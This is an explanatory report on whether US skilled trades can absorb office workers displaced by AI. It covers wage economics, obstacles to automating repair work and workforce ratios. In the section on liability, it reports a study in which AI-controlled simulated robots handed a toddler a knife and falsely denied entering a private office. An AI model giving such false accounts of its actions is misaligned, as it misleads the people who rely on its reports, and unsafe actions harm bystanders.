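# Can the skilled trades absorb knowledge workers displaced by AI?

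## The claim that trades are a refuge from AI

Office workers and students who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do much of their work are now commonly advised to learn a trade. The skilled trades are manual occupations that take months or years to learn, chiefly in construction, installation, maintenance and repair. People who give this advice assume that plumbing, wiring and repair will still be done by people long after software has taken over drafting, coding and bookkeeping, and that contractors cannot find enough staff. Critics reply that households and builders buy only so much trade work, so the trades have room for some of the office workers who might come, but a large inflow would push down pay for everyone in them.

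Some young people are already acting on the advice. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes young people leaving computer science courses and marketing careers for electrical work, nursing and teaching, but reports that researchers have very little data on how many people retrain because of AI. The number of Americans aged 24 or under in registered apprenticeships rose 20% from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can explain at most part of the rise.

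### Who gives the advice

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, has recommended plumbing since at least 2023. At a conference that year, he argued that jobs needing adaptability and physical skill would survive AI for a long time because machines struggle to replicate manual dexterity (Web Summit, *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*). In June 2025, he said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that "a good bet would be to be a plumber" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). When the host asked what he would tell his children if they had no money behind them, he again said they should train as plumbers. He was advising one family rather than proposing a remedy for huge job displacement, which he called more probable than not in the same interview.

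Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Carnegie Mellon University's graduates in May 2026, "Electricians, plumbers, iron workers, technicians, builders—this is your time" (Bove, 2026). Eight months earlier, he had told Britain's Channel 4 News that the build-out of AI data centres would need "hundreds of thousands" of electricians, plumbers and carpenters (Fore, 2025). Nvidia, whose chips fill these data centres, has a stake in this because its growth increasingly depends on their construction (Fortune, 2026). Huang himself expects that AI likely won't destroy jobs at all, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, the company's account of his appearance at Davos in January 2026. His case for the trades is that someone has to build the data centres, whatever happens to office jobs.

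Mike Rowe, who hosted the television series *Dirty Jobs* and runs a foundation that pays for trade training, makes the refuge claim most directly. "AI's coming for the coders. They're not coming for the welders," he told a summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, as quoted in Axios' *Blue-collar revenge*. In Fox Business' *Mike Rowe warns AI will hit white-collar workers hardest*, he says more cautiously that AI is "not yet" coming for the welders. Rowe doesn't think jobs are scarce. In *Reflecting on the Energy and Innovation Summit* (2025), he attributed the whole difficulty to a lack of enthusiasm for jobs that are already open.

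Employers agree, and some of them pay for training. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects AI to replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." and worries about who will staff factories and data centres, Fortune (2026) reported in March. According to an April article in Fortune (2026), the home-improvement chain Lowe's is putting $250 million into training plumbers, carpenters and electricians, and the asset manager BlackRock is putting $100 million into the trades. These firms know their own hiring problems well, but a company that hires electricians benefits from a bigger pool of them even if their pay falls, so the firms' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how newcomers would fare.

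### The argument in steps

Put together from these speakers, the case for the trades runs as follows.

1. AI takes over office tasks first, and employers then need fewer people to do them.
2. Physical work in varied and awkward places stays with people for much longer.
3. The trades are short of staff now.
4. Displaced office workers can therefore retrain and fill the gap.

Many people in the AI industry accept step 1. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and that new jobs probably won't fully make up the loss, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) are more cautious in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They argue that AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, does not predict job loss. Wages may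 rise in some exposed occupations, and others may grow because the work comes to need less expertise. Someone who leaves an exposed job early could therefore leave just as the job is improving.

Step 2 is a claim about time. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, discussed Hinton's plumbing advice in December 2025 and agreed that physical jobs would take longer to automate. Fortune (2025) reported that he still expects it to happen, because companies will collect more training data as they deploy more robots. The economist Pascual Restrepo argues from theory that when AI improves in sudden leaps, workers whose tasks it cannot yet do enjoy "large temporary wage premiums" while other people's pay drops abruptly. According to an April article in Fortune (2026), this strongly resembles the trades today. A refuge that lasts fifteen years could take an accountant of 55 to retirement,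 but it would cover only part of a school-leaver's career.

The argument is weak between steps 3 and 4, because a trade can be short of 50,000 people and still have no room for a million. A forecast about shares of jobs is also easy to mistake for one about numbers of jobs. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* describes the economist Bryan Seegmiller's model, which predicts that blue-collar work will make up a larger share of the jobs that remain after AI. That share can rise without any increase in the number of blue-collar jobs if the number of office jobs falls.

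### The reply in steps

*“Learn to code” they said*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger collapse2050, states the opposing case most clearly. It offers no figures, so its case depends on its reasoning, which is mostly ordinary economics. The argument, including a point about market balance that other critics add, is as follows.

1. People buy a limited amount of trade work. A household with one boiler needs one boiler repaired.
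2. The market for that work is already close to balance, so the places open at today's pay are few beside the number of office workers who might want them.
3. Once those places fill, further newcomers find work only by accepting less, and the lower rate spreads to people already in the trade.
4. Office workers are also customers. If they lose their incomes they put off the new kitchen, firms with fewer staff need less office space, and governments with less tax revenue cut back on public works.
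5. What works for one person therefore fails when millions do it.

The mistake in step 5 is the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of each member of a group individually is true of all of them at once.

Other critics question particular steps in the argument. Lloyd Alter, who writes about sustainable building, doubts that the market for electricians and plumbers is "all that large" and worries that too much of it now depends on data centres (*In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become*, 2026). Dustin Guastella, an official of a Teamsters union branch, accepts in UnHerd (2026) that skilled trades workers have done well lately but argues that the retirements and investment behind their raises will both run out. Jennifer Schwab Wangers, whose company sells products for technical education, points out in Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment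 Crisis* that employers set up their training schemes to fill shortages, not to take in large numbers of displaced professionals.

The reply may not hold equally for every trade. Krishan Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI expects some manual workers to be hurt by both poorer customers and new competitors, while others with particular skills gain because their work complements AI (quoted in Futurism's *Feeling Blue*). For example, demand could rise for electricians who wire data centres and fall for carpenters who fit kitchens for lawyers.

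### How an inflow changes a wage

Much of the dispute is about how wages change when more people want the work, which a hypothetical town can illustrate.

The town has 100 plumbers, who earn $40 an hour. At that wage its households and firms want exactly 100 plumbers, and exactly 100 people are willing to do the job. This is market equilibrium: the number of workers wanted at the going wage equals the number available. Suppose that each $1 off the wage leads customers to want 1.5 more plumbers, because a few more people now go ahead with a second bathroom, and leads 1.5 plumbers to leave for other work. Writing *w* for the hourly wage:

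- plumbers wanted = 100 + 1.5 × (40 − *w*)
- plumbers willing = 100 − 1.5 × (40 − *w*)

Now 30 former office workers finish their training and will take plumbing work at any wage in this range. Economists call this a supply shock, a sudden change in the number of people seeking work in an occupation for reasons unrelated to demand for that work. The 100 in the second line becomes 130. At $40 there are 130 people for 100 jobs, so some of them offer to work for less, and the wage falls until the two lines are equal again. That happens when 3 × (40 − *w*) = 30, so the new wage is $30. The town then has 115 working plumbers, including the 30 newcomers. Fifteen of the original 100 have left, and those who stayed earn a quarter less than before.

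A single newcomer would have lowered the wage by 33 cents, which nobody would notice. So the advice can be good for one person but a bad plan for a whole profession.

How far the wage falls depends on how strongly customers respond. In the town, a 25% fall in the wage raised the number of plumbers wanted by 15%, or 0.6% for each 1%. This ratio is the labour demand elasticity (ε_D), and demand is inelastic when it is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. The labour supply elasticity (ε_S), also 0.6 here, is the percentage fall in the number of people willing to do the job when the wage falls by 1%. If each $1 off the wage had created six more jobs instead of 1.5, demand would have been elastic, with a ratio of 2.4, and the wage would have stopped falling at $36, with 124 plumbers at work. Plumbers' combined earnings were $4,000 an hour before the inflow. With elastic demand they rise to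 $4,464, and with inelastic demand they fall to $3,450 and are shared among more people.

A related measure, the price elasticity of demand (η), is the percentage rise in purchases of a service when its price falls by 1%. Hinton illustrated the two extremes in his podcast interview, though he was talking about office work. His niece answers complaints to a health service, and a chatbot has cut her time per letter from 25 minutes to five. Patients don't write more complaints because replies are cheaper to produce, so the service needs fewer people like her. He thinks healthcare itself is different because people would happily use five times as much of it if doctors became five times as efficient. In his view, most jobs are not like healthcare. Evidence is needed to determine whether demand for plumbing repairs behaves more like demand for complaint replies or demand for healthcare.

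Newcomers may not lower pay in a trade with a shortage, where employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. If the town's wage had been stuck at $30 before the newcomers arrived because contractors were slow to raise pay, customers would have wanted 115 plumbers and only 85 people would have been willing to do the work. Thirty newcomers would fill that gap without lowering anyone's pay, although the 85 would miss the raise to $40 that competition for staff might have brought them. The same 30 people can therefore leave the wage unchanged or cut it by a quarter, depending on whether the trade was short of staff when they came, so it matters what contractors mean when they report a shortage.

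### What counts as a trade, and as absorbing someone

The trades include electricians, plumbers, pipefitters, carpenters, bricklayers, roofers, vehicle and factory mechanics, and the technicians who install and repair heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) systems. Welders are a borderline case because US statistics class them as factory production workers, but advice to enter the trades nearly always includes them. Nursing and teaching are not trades, though many of the people Yoder describes chose them for the same reason. Warehouse and kitchen jobs that people can learn in days are not trades either.

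Knowledge workers are people whose output is mainly information or decisions, such as programmers, accountants, lawyers, analysts and administrators. Someone who prices jobs at a desk for an electrical contractor is also a knowledge worker, because the term depends on the person's work, whatever the employer's industry. A displaced worker is anyone who loses a job, or cannot enter an occupation, because demand for that work has fallen. A law firm that stops hiring juniors therefore displaces people even if it lays no one off.

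The trades can absorb displaced knowledge workers only if they offer lasting jobs, the newcomers don't take a large pay cut, and pay doesn't fall much for existing tradespeople.

1. **Places.** There are enough lasting jobs for the number of people who come. Temporary sites count for less: Bove notes that workers who build data centres have no guarantee of a permanent job when their part is done.
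2. **Access.** The people who lost office jobs can actually get those places. They need training, someone willing to train them, money to live on meanwhile, and often a licence, where the law reserves the work for people with a set qualification.
3. **Pay.** Real wages, meaning pay after allowing for inflation, hold up for newcomers and for existing tradespeople alike.

Newcomers can fail the third test even if trade wages don't change. Wangers puts entry-level pay for an HVAC technician at $20 to $25 an hour in many parts of the United States, a steep drop for someone fifteen years into a six-figure career. The tests can also conflict. In the town with inelastic demand, all 30 newcomers find work, but pay falls by a quarter. A licensing rule that let in only five would keep the wage above $38 but shut out the other 25.

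All three tests leave out what people get from work besides money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It found that only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third valued it chiefly for the work itself, with little difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers. A lawyer who retrains as an electrician may lose or gain something that wages don't measure.

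## Why trade work is harder to automate than office work

The case for the trades assumes that people will keep doing physical work well after software has taken over office work. Several obstacles have kept machines out of physical work so far, and some may last longer than others. Movement, perception and scarce training data are research problems, and researchers made unusually fast progress on them in the autumn of 2026. Cost and legal responsibility also depend on businesses, insurers and courts, which tend to change more slowly.

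### What makes physical work hard for machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play draughts like an adult but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He explained this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight, balance and grasp, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find the older skills effortless and underestimate them. An electrician who feeds a cable through a ceiling barely thinks about her fingers, but a machine has to cope with friction, slack and a cable end that no camera can see. The paradox describes what has been hard for machines so far and doesn't imply that it will always be hard.

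Much of a tradesperson's skill is also tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. For example, a plumber stops tightening a brass fitting when it feels right, and another quarter-turn might crack it. Older software needed a programmer to write down a rule for when to stop. Today's AI learns from examples instead, but somebody has to supply them.

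Office work produces emails, spreadsheets and code as a by-product, which give AI examples to learn from. A study of American job adverts by Schubert found that firms that moved further towards remote work in the pandemic later mentioned AI in more of their adverts (cited in Steele and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*). A likely reason is that remote work had made people write down what they used to pass on in person, and written instructions are easier to give to software. Plumbers never worked remotely, and most of what they know is still not written down.

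Robots have far less data to learn from than large language models do. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models, and nobody has recorded physical movement on a similar scale. Google also describes the need for a lot of physical data as a difficulty, and is partly addressing it by generating data in simulation, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

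*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. On four simulated humanoid tasks, the model succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% of the time with them. The benefit shrank as tasks differed more from those demonstrated, and the researchers found demonstrations expensive to collect on real robots. A robot sent to fix a leak in a particular house would have no demonstrations of that job to learn from.

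Work sites are also irregular. A building site changes from day to day, and no two old houses have their pipes in the same place. *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments* (Athow and Hale, 2026) takes its title from a remark about how badly such places suit autonomous machines. Dust and poor light add to the difficulty. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated contest between four leading AI models. All four scored lower when the testers added noise to the camera image or blocked part of the lens. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it only after someone told it to hold the handles.

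The price of a robot's body is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, less than the price of a plumber's van, though dexterous hands cost extra. Running the robot can still be expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that evaluates robot software, reports that in November 2026 the best language model needed about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each of the hardest tasks it completed on one set of real robots. Plumbers in the hypothetical town earned $40 an hour, so the computing alone cost almost six times as much as half an hour of their labour. A car factory can also spread the cost of a robot over many thousands of identical parts. A repair firm would need one machine that could do everything its plumbers do, and that machine would sit idle while travelling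 between jobs.

Unclear liability is another obstacle to automating trade work. If a robot floods three flats, the contractor, the robot's maker and the company behind its AI model can each argue that another of them is responsible. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and repair robots have almost none. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot and found failures of the kind an insurer might worry about. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The larger Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these scenes to provoke failures, so the rates don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use. Still, false reports would matter a great deal in the trades, because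 a customer can't see a bad joint once the plaster is back on. Liability is more likely to delay robots than to stop them, since driverless taxis raised similar questions and now carry paying passengers.

### One repair in an old building

Some parts of a job can be much easier to automate than others. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) split a plumber's callout for a burst pipe into about a dozen small steps, from taking the call to filing the record. They point out that a language model can already handle the scheduling, the conversation with the customer and the invoice, but "no deployed system can crawl under the sink".

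The table extends their example to a hypothetical third-floor flat in a 1920s building, where a brown stain has appeared on the ceiling below the bathroom. It gives a judgement of who or what could do each step in late 2026.

| Step | Who or what can do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take the call, note the symptoms, book a visit | Software | The work is all language |
| Suggest likely causes and a parts list | Software, with a plumber's check | Photographs show the stain but not the pipe |
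| Drive to the building | A driverless vehicle, in some cities | Roads are mapped and follow rules |
| Carry tools up to the flat | Perhaps a robot | Walking is a fairly mature skill, but old stairs are narrow |
| Close a valve that nobody has turned for 30 years | A person | Too much force shears the stem and floods the flat |
| Find the leak behind the plaster | A person with instruments | The evidence is partly sound, damp and touch |
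| Open the wall without hitting a cable | A person | No accurate drawing of the wall exists |
| Cut out the bad section and join new pipe to old metal | A person | The old pipe may crumble, and some metals corrode each other |
| Test the joint under pressure | A person, with software reading the gauge | Someone has to fix the joint if it weeps |
| Patch the wall | A person | Drywall machines suit large, flat, new surfaces |
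| Send the invoice and file the record | Software | The work is all language and numbers |

Diagnosis seems harder to automate when the evidence is physical. Gao and Huang used language models to break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, and scored groups of these steps for automatability from 0 to 1. Steps that involve inspecting and analysing were first grouped together because their wording is similar. When the researchers divided that group more finely, monitoring physical equipment scored 0.031 and analysing data scored 0.604. An accountant looking for an error starts with data, but a plumber looking for a leak has to get to the evidence first, which is often most of the job. The ratings behind these scores also came from language models, so they are weak evidence for the exact values, but rater error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

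Software can also reduce the number of plumbers a town needs without automating any repairs. Suppose plumbers spend a fifth of their day on calls, quotes, invoices and records, and software takes over all of it. Eighty plumbers could then do the repairs that used to occupy 100. Unless customers bought more repairs, the trade would have room for 20 fewer newcomers.

### What exposure scores measure

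Most published rankings of jobs that AI might affect start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks, abilities and activities of each occupation. Researchers score how well AI can handle each item, then average the scores to get the occupation's AI exposure.

Steele and Cruz, for example, used 1.9 million queries to Claude from one week of August 2025, each matched to one of 17,659 O\*NET tasks. They assumed that AI could do 80% of each task in the most heavily queried group and smaller shares of tasks with fewer queries, with a reduction to 40% for tasks where people mostly used Claude as an assistant. About 85% of tasks had no queries. They assumed AI could do 5% of each of these, reasoning that it could offer a few useful tips even on repairing a kitchen sink.

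Suppose a plumber has 20 tasks, of which two (writing quotes and answering customers) are in the top group and score 80%, while the other 18 have no queries and score 5%. The plumber's average is (2 × 80 + 18 × 5) / 20 = 12.5%. An accountant with 14 tasks in the top group and six without queries would average (14 × 80 + 6 × 5) / 20 = 57.5%. Steele and Cruz then average this figure with a second one based on ChatGPT use, which they could calculate only for 41 broad activities and which lies between 27% and 40% for every occupation. If the second figure is 29% for the plumber and 38% for the accountant, their final scores are about 21% and 48%. The second figure pulls every occupation towards the middle, so an occupation in which nobody uses AI for anything still scores about 16%.

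Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used a different measure in a study that first circulated in 2013. They estimated the probability that computers could take over a whole occupation. They labelled 70 jobs by hand, then extended the pattern to 702 using nine obstacles to automation, including manual dexterity, awkward working positions, originality and persuasion. Electricians came out at 15%, plumbers at 35%, computer programmers at 48% and accountants at 94%. By this measure, plumbers were only a little safer than programmers, and many building workers were at greater risk than either, including carpenters at 72% and roofers at 90%.

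Measures designed around newer AI put programmers and tradespeople much further apart. Felten and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 people whether AI applications such as translation and image recognition could help with each of 52 human abilities, and accountants were among the ten most exposed occupations. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated 19,265 tasks by whether a language model could help someone do them in half the time without losing quality. Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, combined those ratings with data on how Claude was used in 2025. They found that programmers were the most exposed occupation, with AI covering roughly three-quarters of their work. Electricians and plumbers score well below average on all three measures. The ranking of carpenters and programmers has reversed in about a decade, although neither job has changed much.

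Gao and Huang tested this reversal across 618 occupations. The more language an occupation involved, the lower its 2013 score tended to be (a correlation of −0.40), whereas language-heavy work scores as more exposed on the newer measures. They conclude that a ranking reflects the technology of its time rather than permanent features of the work. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses a ranking to choose a career, because a career outlasts several rankings. Rankings also depend heavily on the evidence used. Michael Webb's 2020 measure matched tasks to the wording of AI patents. Since inventors are more likely to patent hardware than a chatbot's ability to write a memo, his scores give more weight to physical machines, as Steele and Cruz note.

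Plumbers' low exposure to language models is weak evidence about whether robots could do their work. Eloundou and colleagues counted what a model could do alone or with extra software, and left robots out. Measures based on people's queries to language models have the same gap, because people don't use those queries to get physical tasks such as soldering done. The distinction between language models and robots has also become less useful since Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings. General-purpose language models now control robots by writing code, and in November 2026 they held the top two places in Playground's index of robot skill, ahead of every system designed only for robots.

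### What robots could do in late 2026

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced its most capable model yet for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a trial with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots running the company's models worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers, and Gasgoo reported a 96% success rate (*Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

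A 96% success rate on real production lines is strong for a factory, because a worker can fix the occasional bracket the robot gets wrong. Errors matter more in a repair, because its steps depend on one another. If a robot gets each step right 96% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a ten-step job 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time and a 20-step job 44% of the time. These rates would be higher if the robot noticed and corrected its own mistakes, and lower if its mistakes caused further damage, such as a cracked pipe.

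Google's figures for the previous version of the model cover tasks closer to trade work. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with dexterous hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Fitting the bulb requires lining up a thread and feeling it catch, and plumbers and electricians routinely do similar work. The newer model raised success rates by 30% to 100% over earlier ones, depending on the task. If the largest of those gains applied to screwing in a bulb, the success rate would be 72%, still far below what a customer would accept.

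General-purpose language models can now do some of this work as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated Unitree G1 on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in, and every model could walk the robot to the right place. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

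Using new rooms makes this a better test of work in irregular places than a factory would be, but it still leaves out most of what makes repair difficult. The robot was given a task it had already practiced, whereas a plumber often has to work out what the task is. Every model failed with cloth, and plumbers also use materials that bend and stretch, such as sealant, tape and flexible hose. A simulated robot can also try again without consequences.

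That last difference mattered on real machines. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that letting the model take up to ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on one demanding simulated benchmark, because it could spot a failed move and try something else. The researchers then tested it on eight configurations of real robots, including single arms, a wheeled machine and a humanoid. There, safety limits, mechanical limits and the need to act in time kept it from relying on extra attempts. It was good at grasping objects on a table but weak at precise contact, soft materials and long jobs. It also often struggled to tell whether it had succeeded, and it could not reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced the version they tested, so some of these weaknesses may already have eased.

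Builders, meanwhile, are buying machines that do much less. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reports that excavators without operators are digging on American infrastructure projects for contractors such as Sundt and Zachry. *This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a robot that finishes plasterboard walls three times as fast as people do, and whose developer has $20 million to teach it more trades. Contractors' use of jobsite robots more than doubled in 2026, according to a survey covered by the trade magazine Contractor (2026), though robots may still be on few sites. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small machines that repeat one task have succeeded most so far. Robots already compete for some building work, but those that dig trenches or smooth walls are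 no closer to being able to repair a boiler.

### New buildings, old buildings and the risk to each trade

Designers can make a new building easier for robots to work on by specifying flat walls and identical pipe runs, and by putting every cable in a digital model that the robot uses from the start. Prefabrication changes the work further, because a factory makes whole bathrooms, wall panels or racks of pipework and a crew on site only connects them. Most of the plumbing and wiring is then done indoors at a bench, where standard parts and steady lighting remove much of the irregularity that makes trade work hard to automate. Ordinary industrial robots can do part of the work in these conditions.

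It is uncertain how far builders will shift work into factories. In Sweden, factories produce parts for most new detached houses. In the United States, only a few per cent of new houses come from factories. Katerra, which raised more than $2 billion to industrialise American building, went bankrupt in 2021. A housing factory needs steady orders to cover its fixed costs, but construction orders rise and fall sharply. Better robots would lower the cost of each unit but would not make orders steadier.

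Prefabrication is of little use for repairs in existing buildings. A plumber still has to visit a flat to trace a leak, and earlier owners may have left several kinds of pipe and no drawings. A tradesperson's risk from automation therefore depends less on job title than on how much of the job is repetitive work on new buildings.

| Work | Likely risk from robots | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation, plasterboard finishing | Highest; machines are on sites now | Large areas, one repeated action, easy checking |
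| Roofing, bricklaying and framing on new buildings | High if designs become standard | Repeated units, and much of the work can move to a factory |
| Wiring and pipework in new buildings, including data centres | Medium | Repeated layouts, but many connections that need precise contact |
| Repairing plumbing, wiring and heating in old buildings | Lowest | Unknown layouts, worn parts, costly mistakes |

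These rankings are a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested all four kinds of work on the same robots. They broadly fit Frey and Osborne's old figures, in which roofers were far more at risk of automation than electricians. They also suggest a possible problem with the advice of people like Jensen Huang, who point newcomers towards data centres. A hall with thousands of identical racks is one of the most regular places an electrician can work, so robots may be able to do electrical work there well before they can do it in old houses.

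### How long the difference might last

Playground makes the most optimistic recent forecast for robots. In November 2026, the best language model completed 10% of the hardest tasks on the real robots in one benchmark. If the pace since September continues for a year, that will rise to about 90%, at roughly three minutes and $12 a task. If progress returns to its average pace of the past two years, it will reach only about 25%. Less than three months of data are available for choosing between these forecasts, and Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so it has some commercial interest in optimism about robots. But the recent jump is real. Precision tasks, which are the closest to fitting a pipe, had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, and then the leading system's odds of completing them rose 21-fold in three months.

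Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, disagrees. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain pathetic compared with human hands beyond 2036. He wrote this before the autumn's results, but those came mostly from simulations and laboratories, while his forecast is about deployable robots. Earlier forecasts have been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of them and found that they usually put general-purpose robots about ten years away. An analyst did so in 1983, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. These failures are a good reason to doubt the next forecast, but they don't rule out a measured improvement.

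A machine that works in tests usually takes a long time to become a service that people can hire. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Repair robots may face a harder problem, because the insides of old buildings vary more than roads do. They could still spread faster than driverless taxis did, because the models that control them also improve through work done for other purposes, and a mistake in a bathroom repair is less likely to kill someone than a driving mistake.

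An American electrician or plumber usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, so someone who starts in January 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032. Under Playground's fast forecast, robots would pass most of today's hardest laboratory tests before that apprentice finished the first year. If a usable repair service then took another decade, as driverless taxis did, the apprentice would have about five or six years of qualified work before robots began to compete. If Brooks is right, the apprentice would have those years and probably many more before facing that competition.

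The speed at which office jobs disappear is also linked to how fast robots improve. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill at controlling robots. If AI displaces programmers and accountants very quickly, the same models are likely to be getting better at physical work too, so the trades may protect people for the least time when the most people need them. The trades would protect people for longest if AI took over office work while problems with data, hardware and liability held robots back. This is possible because better coding alone doesn't solve those problems.

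## How many displaced workers there could be for each trade job

The trades can take in only a limited number of people, no matter how long robots remain unable to do the work. The hypothetical town had 30 newcomers for 100 plumbers. A realistic number of newcomers depends on how many knowledge workers there are, what share of them AI displaces, and what share of those displaced look for trade work.

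### The two workforces

The table below uses employee counts for May 2025 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces.

| Occupation group | Employees (millions) |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 |
| Management | 11.1 |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 |
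| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.5 |
| Legal | 1.3 |
| All knowledge occupations | 52.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 6.4 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.1 |
| All trade occupations | 12.5 |

That makes about 4.2 knowledge workers for each trade worker, but the groups are imprecise. Office support includes about 508,000 postal workers, the arts group includes athletes and florists, and the construction group includes 1.1 million labourers, many of whom learned the job in days. The knowledge total leaves out 9.1 million people in education, whose work is partly handling information and partly looking after children. Adding them would raise the ratio to 4.9, while dropping office support instead would lower it to 2.7.

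The survey also omits self-employed people, but including them makes little difference to the ratio, because many lawyers, designers and managers work for themselves, as do many plumbers and carpenters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* includes the self-employed, and its 2024 figures give 58.3 million knowledge workers and 14.1 million trade workers, a ratio of 4.1.

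The ratio is far higher for the trades people usually recommend. The United States has about 757,000 employed electricians, 466,000 plumbers and pipefitters, and 410,000 heating and cooling mechanics. Together they number 1.63 million, slightly fewer than the country's software developers. There are 32 knowledge workers for every employee in those three trades.

### From displaced workers to an inflow

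The inflow, as a percentage of existing trade jobs, is the share of knowledge workers displaced, times the share of those who seek trade work, times 4.17 (the ratio of knowledge workers to trade workers). If AI displaces 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of those displaced seek trade work, the inflow is 5% × 0.25 × 4.17 = 5.2% of existing trade jobs.

| Knowledge workers displaced | Number of people | A tenth seek trade work | A quarter seek trade work | All seek trade work |
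|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 million | 0.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 2.61 million | 2.1% | 5.2% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 5.21 million | 4.2% | 10.4% | 41.7% |

The largest inflow in the table is 50 times the smallest, so people who disagree about whether the trades have room may be assuming different inflows. The last column is an upper limit that no real inflow would reach, because some displaced workers will retire, find other office work or go into nursing. But critics of the advice often compare the total number of office workers with the number of trade jobs, which amounts to using that column.

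The speed of displacement matters as much as its size. Suppose again that AI displaces 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of them, about 652,000 people, seek trade work. If this happens over two years, 326,000 people start looking for trade work each year, equal to 2.6% of trade employment. Over ten years, the annual figure is 65,000, or 0.5%. Tradespeople retire every year, so many more jobs open up over ten years than over two. Contractors can also train only a limited number of people at once. If each newcomer spends a year looking for an opening, 326,000 people are looking at any one time in the fast case and 65,000 in the slow one.

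A slow decline also displaces different people than a fast one. An accounting firm can shrink by 5% over ten years by not replacing some of the partners and clerks who retire. Few accountants then lose their jobs, and the people who have to look elsewhere are mostly graduates the firm would once have hired. Graduates have less to unlearn and fewer bills to pay while they train. They could also stay in a trade for 40 years, whereas a displaced accountant of 55 might stay for ten.

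### What has happened so far

Unemployment figures show little sign of mass displacement among office workers. In October 2026, the US unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Before seasonal adjustment, the rate was 2.1% in management, business and finance, 3.7% in office support and 4.0% in construction and extraction.

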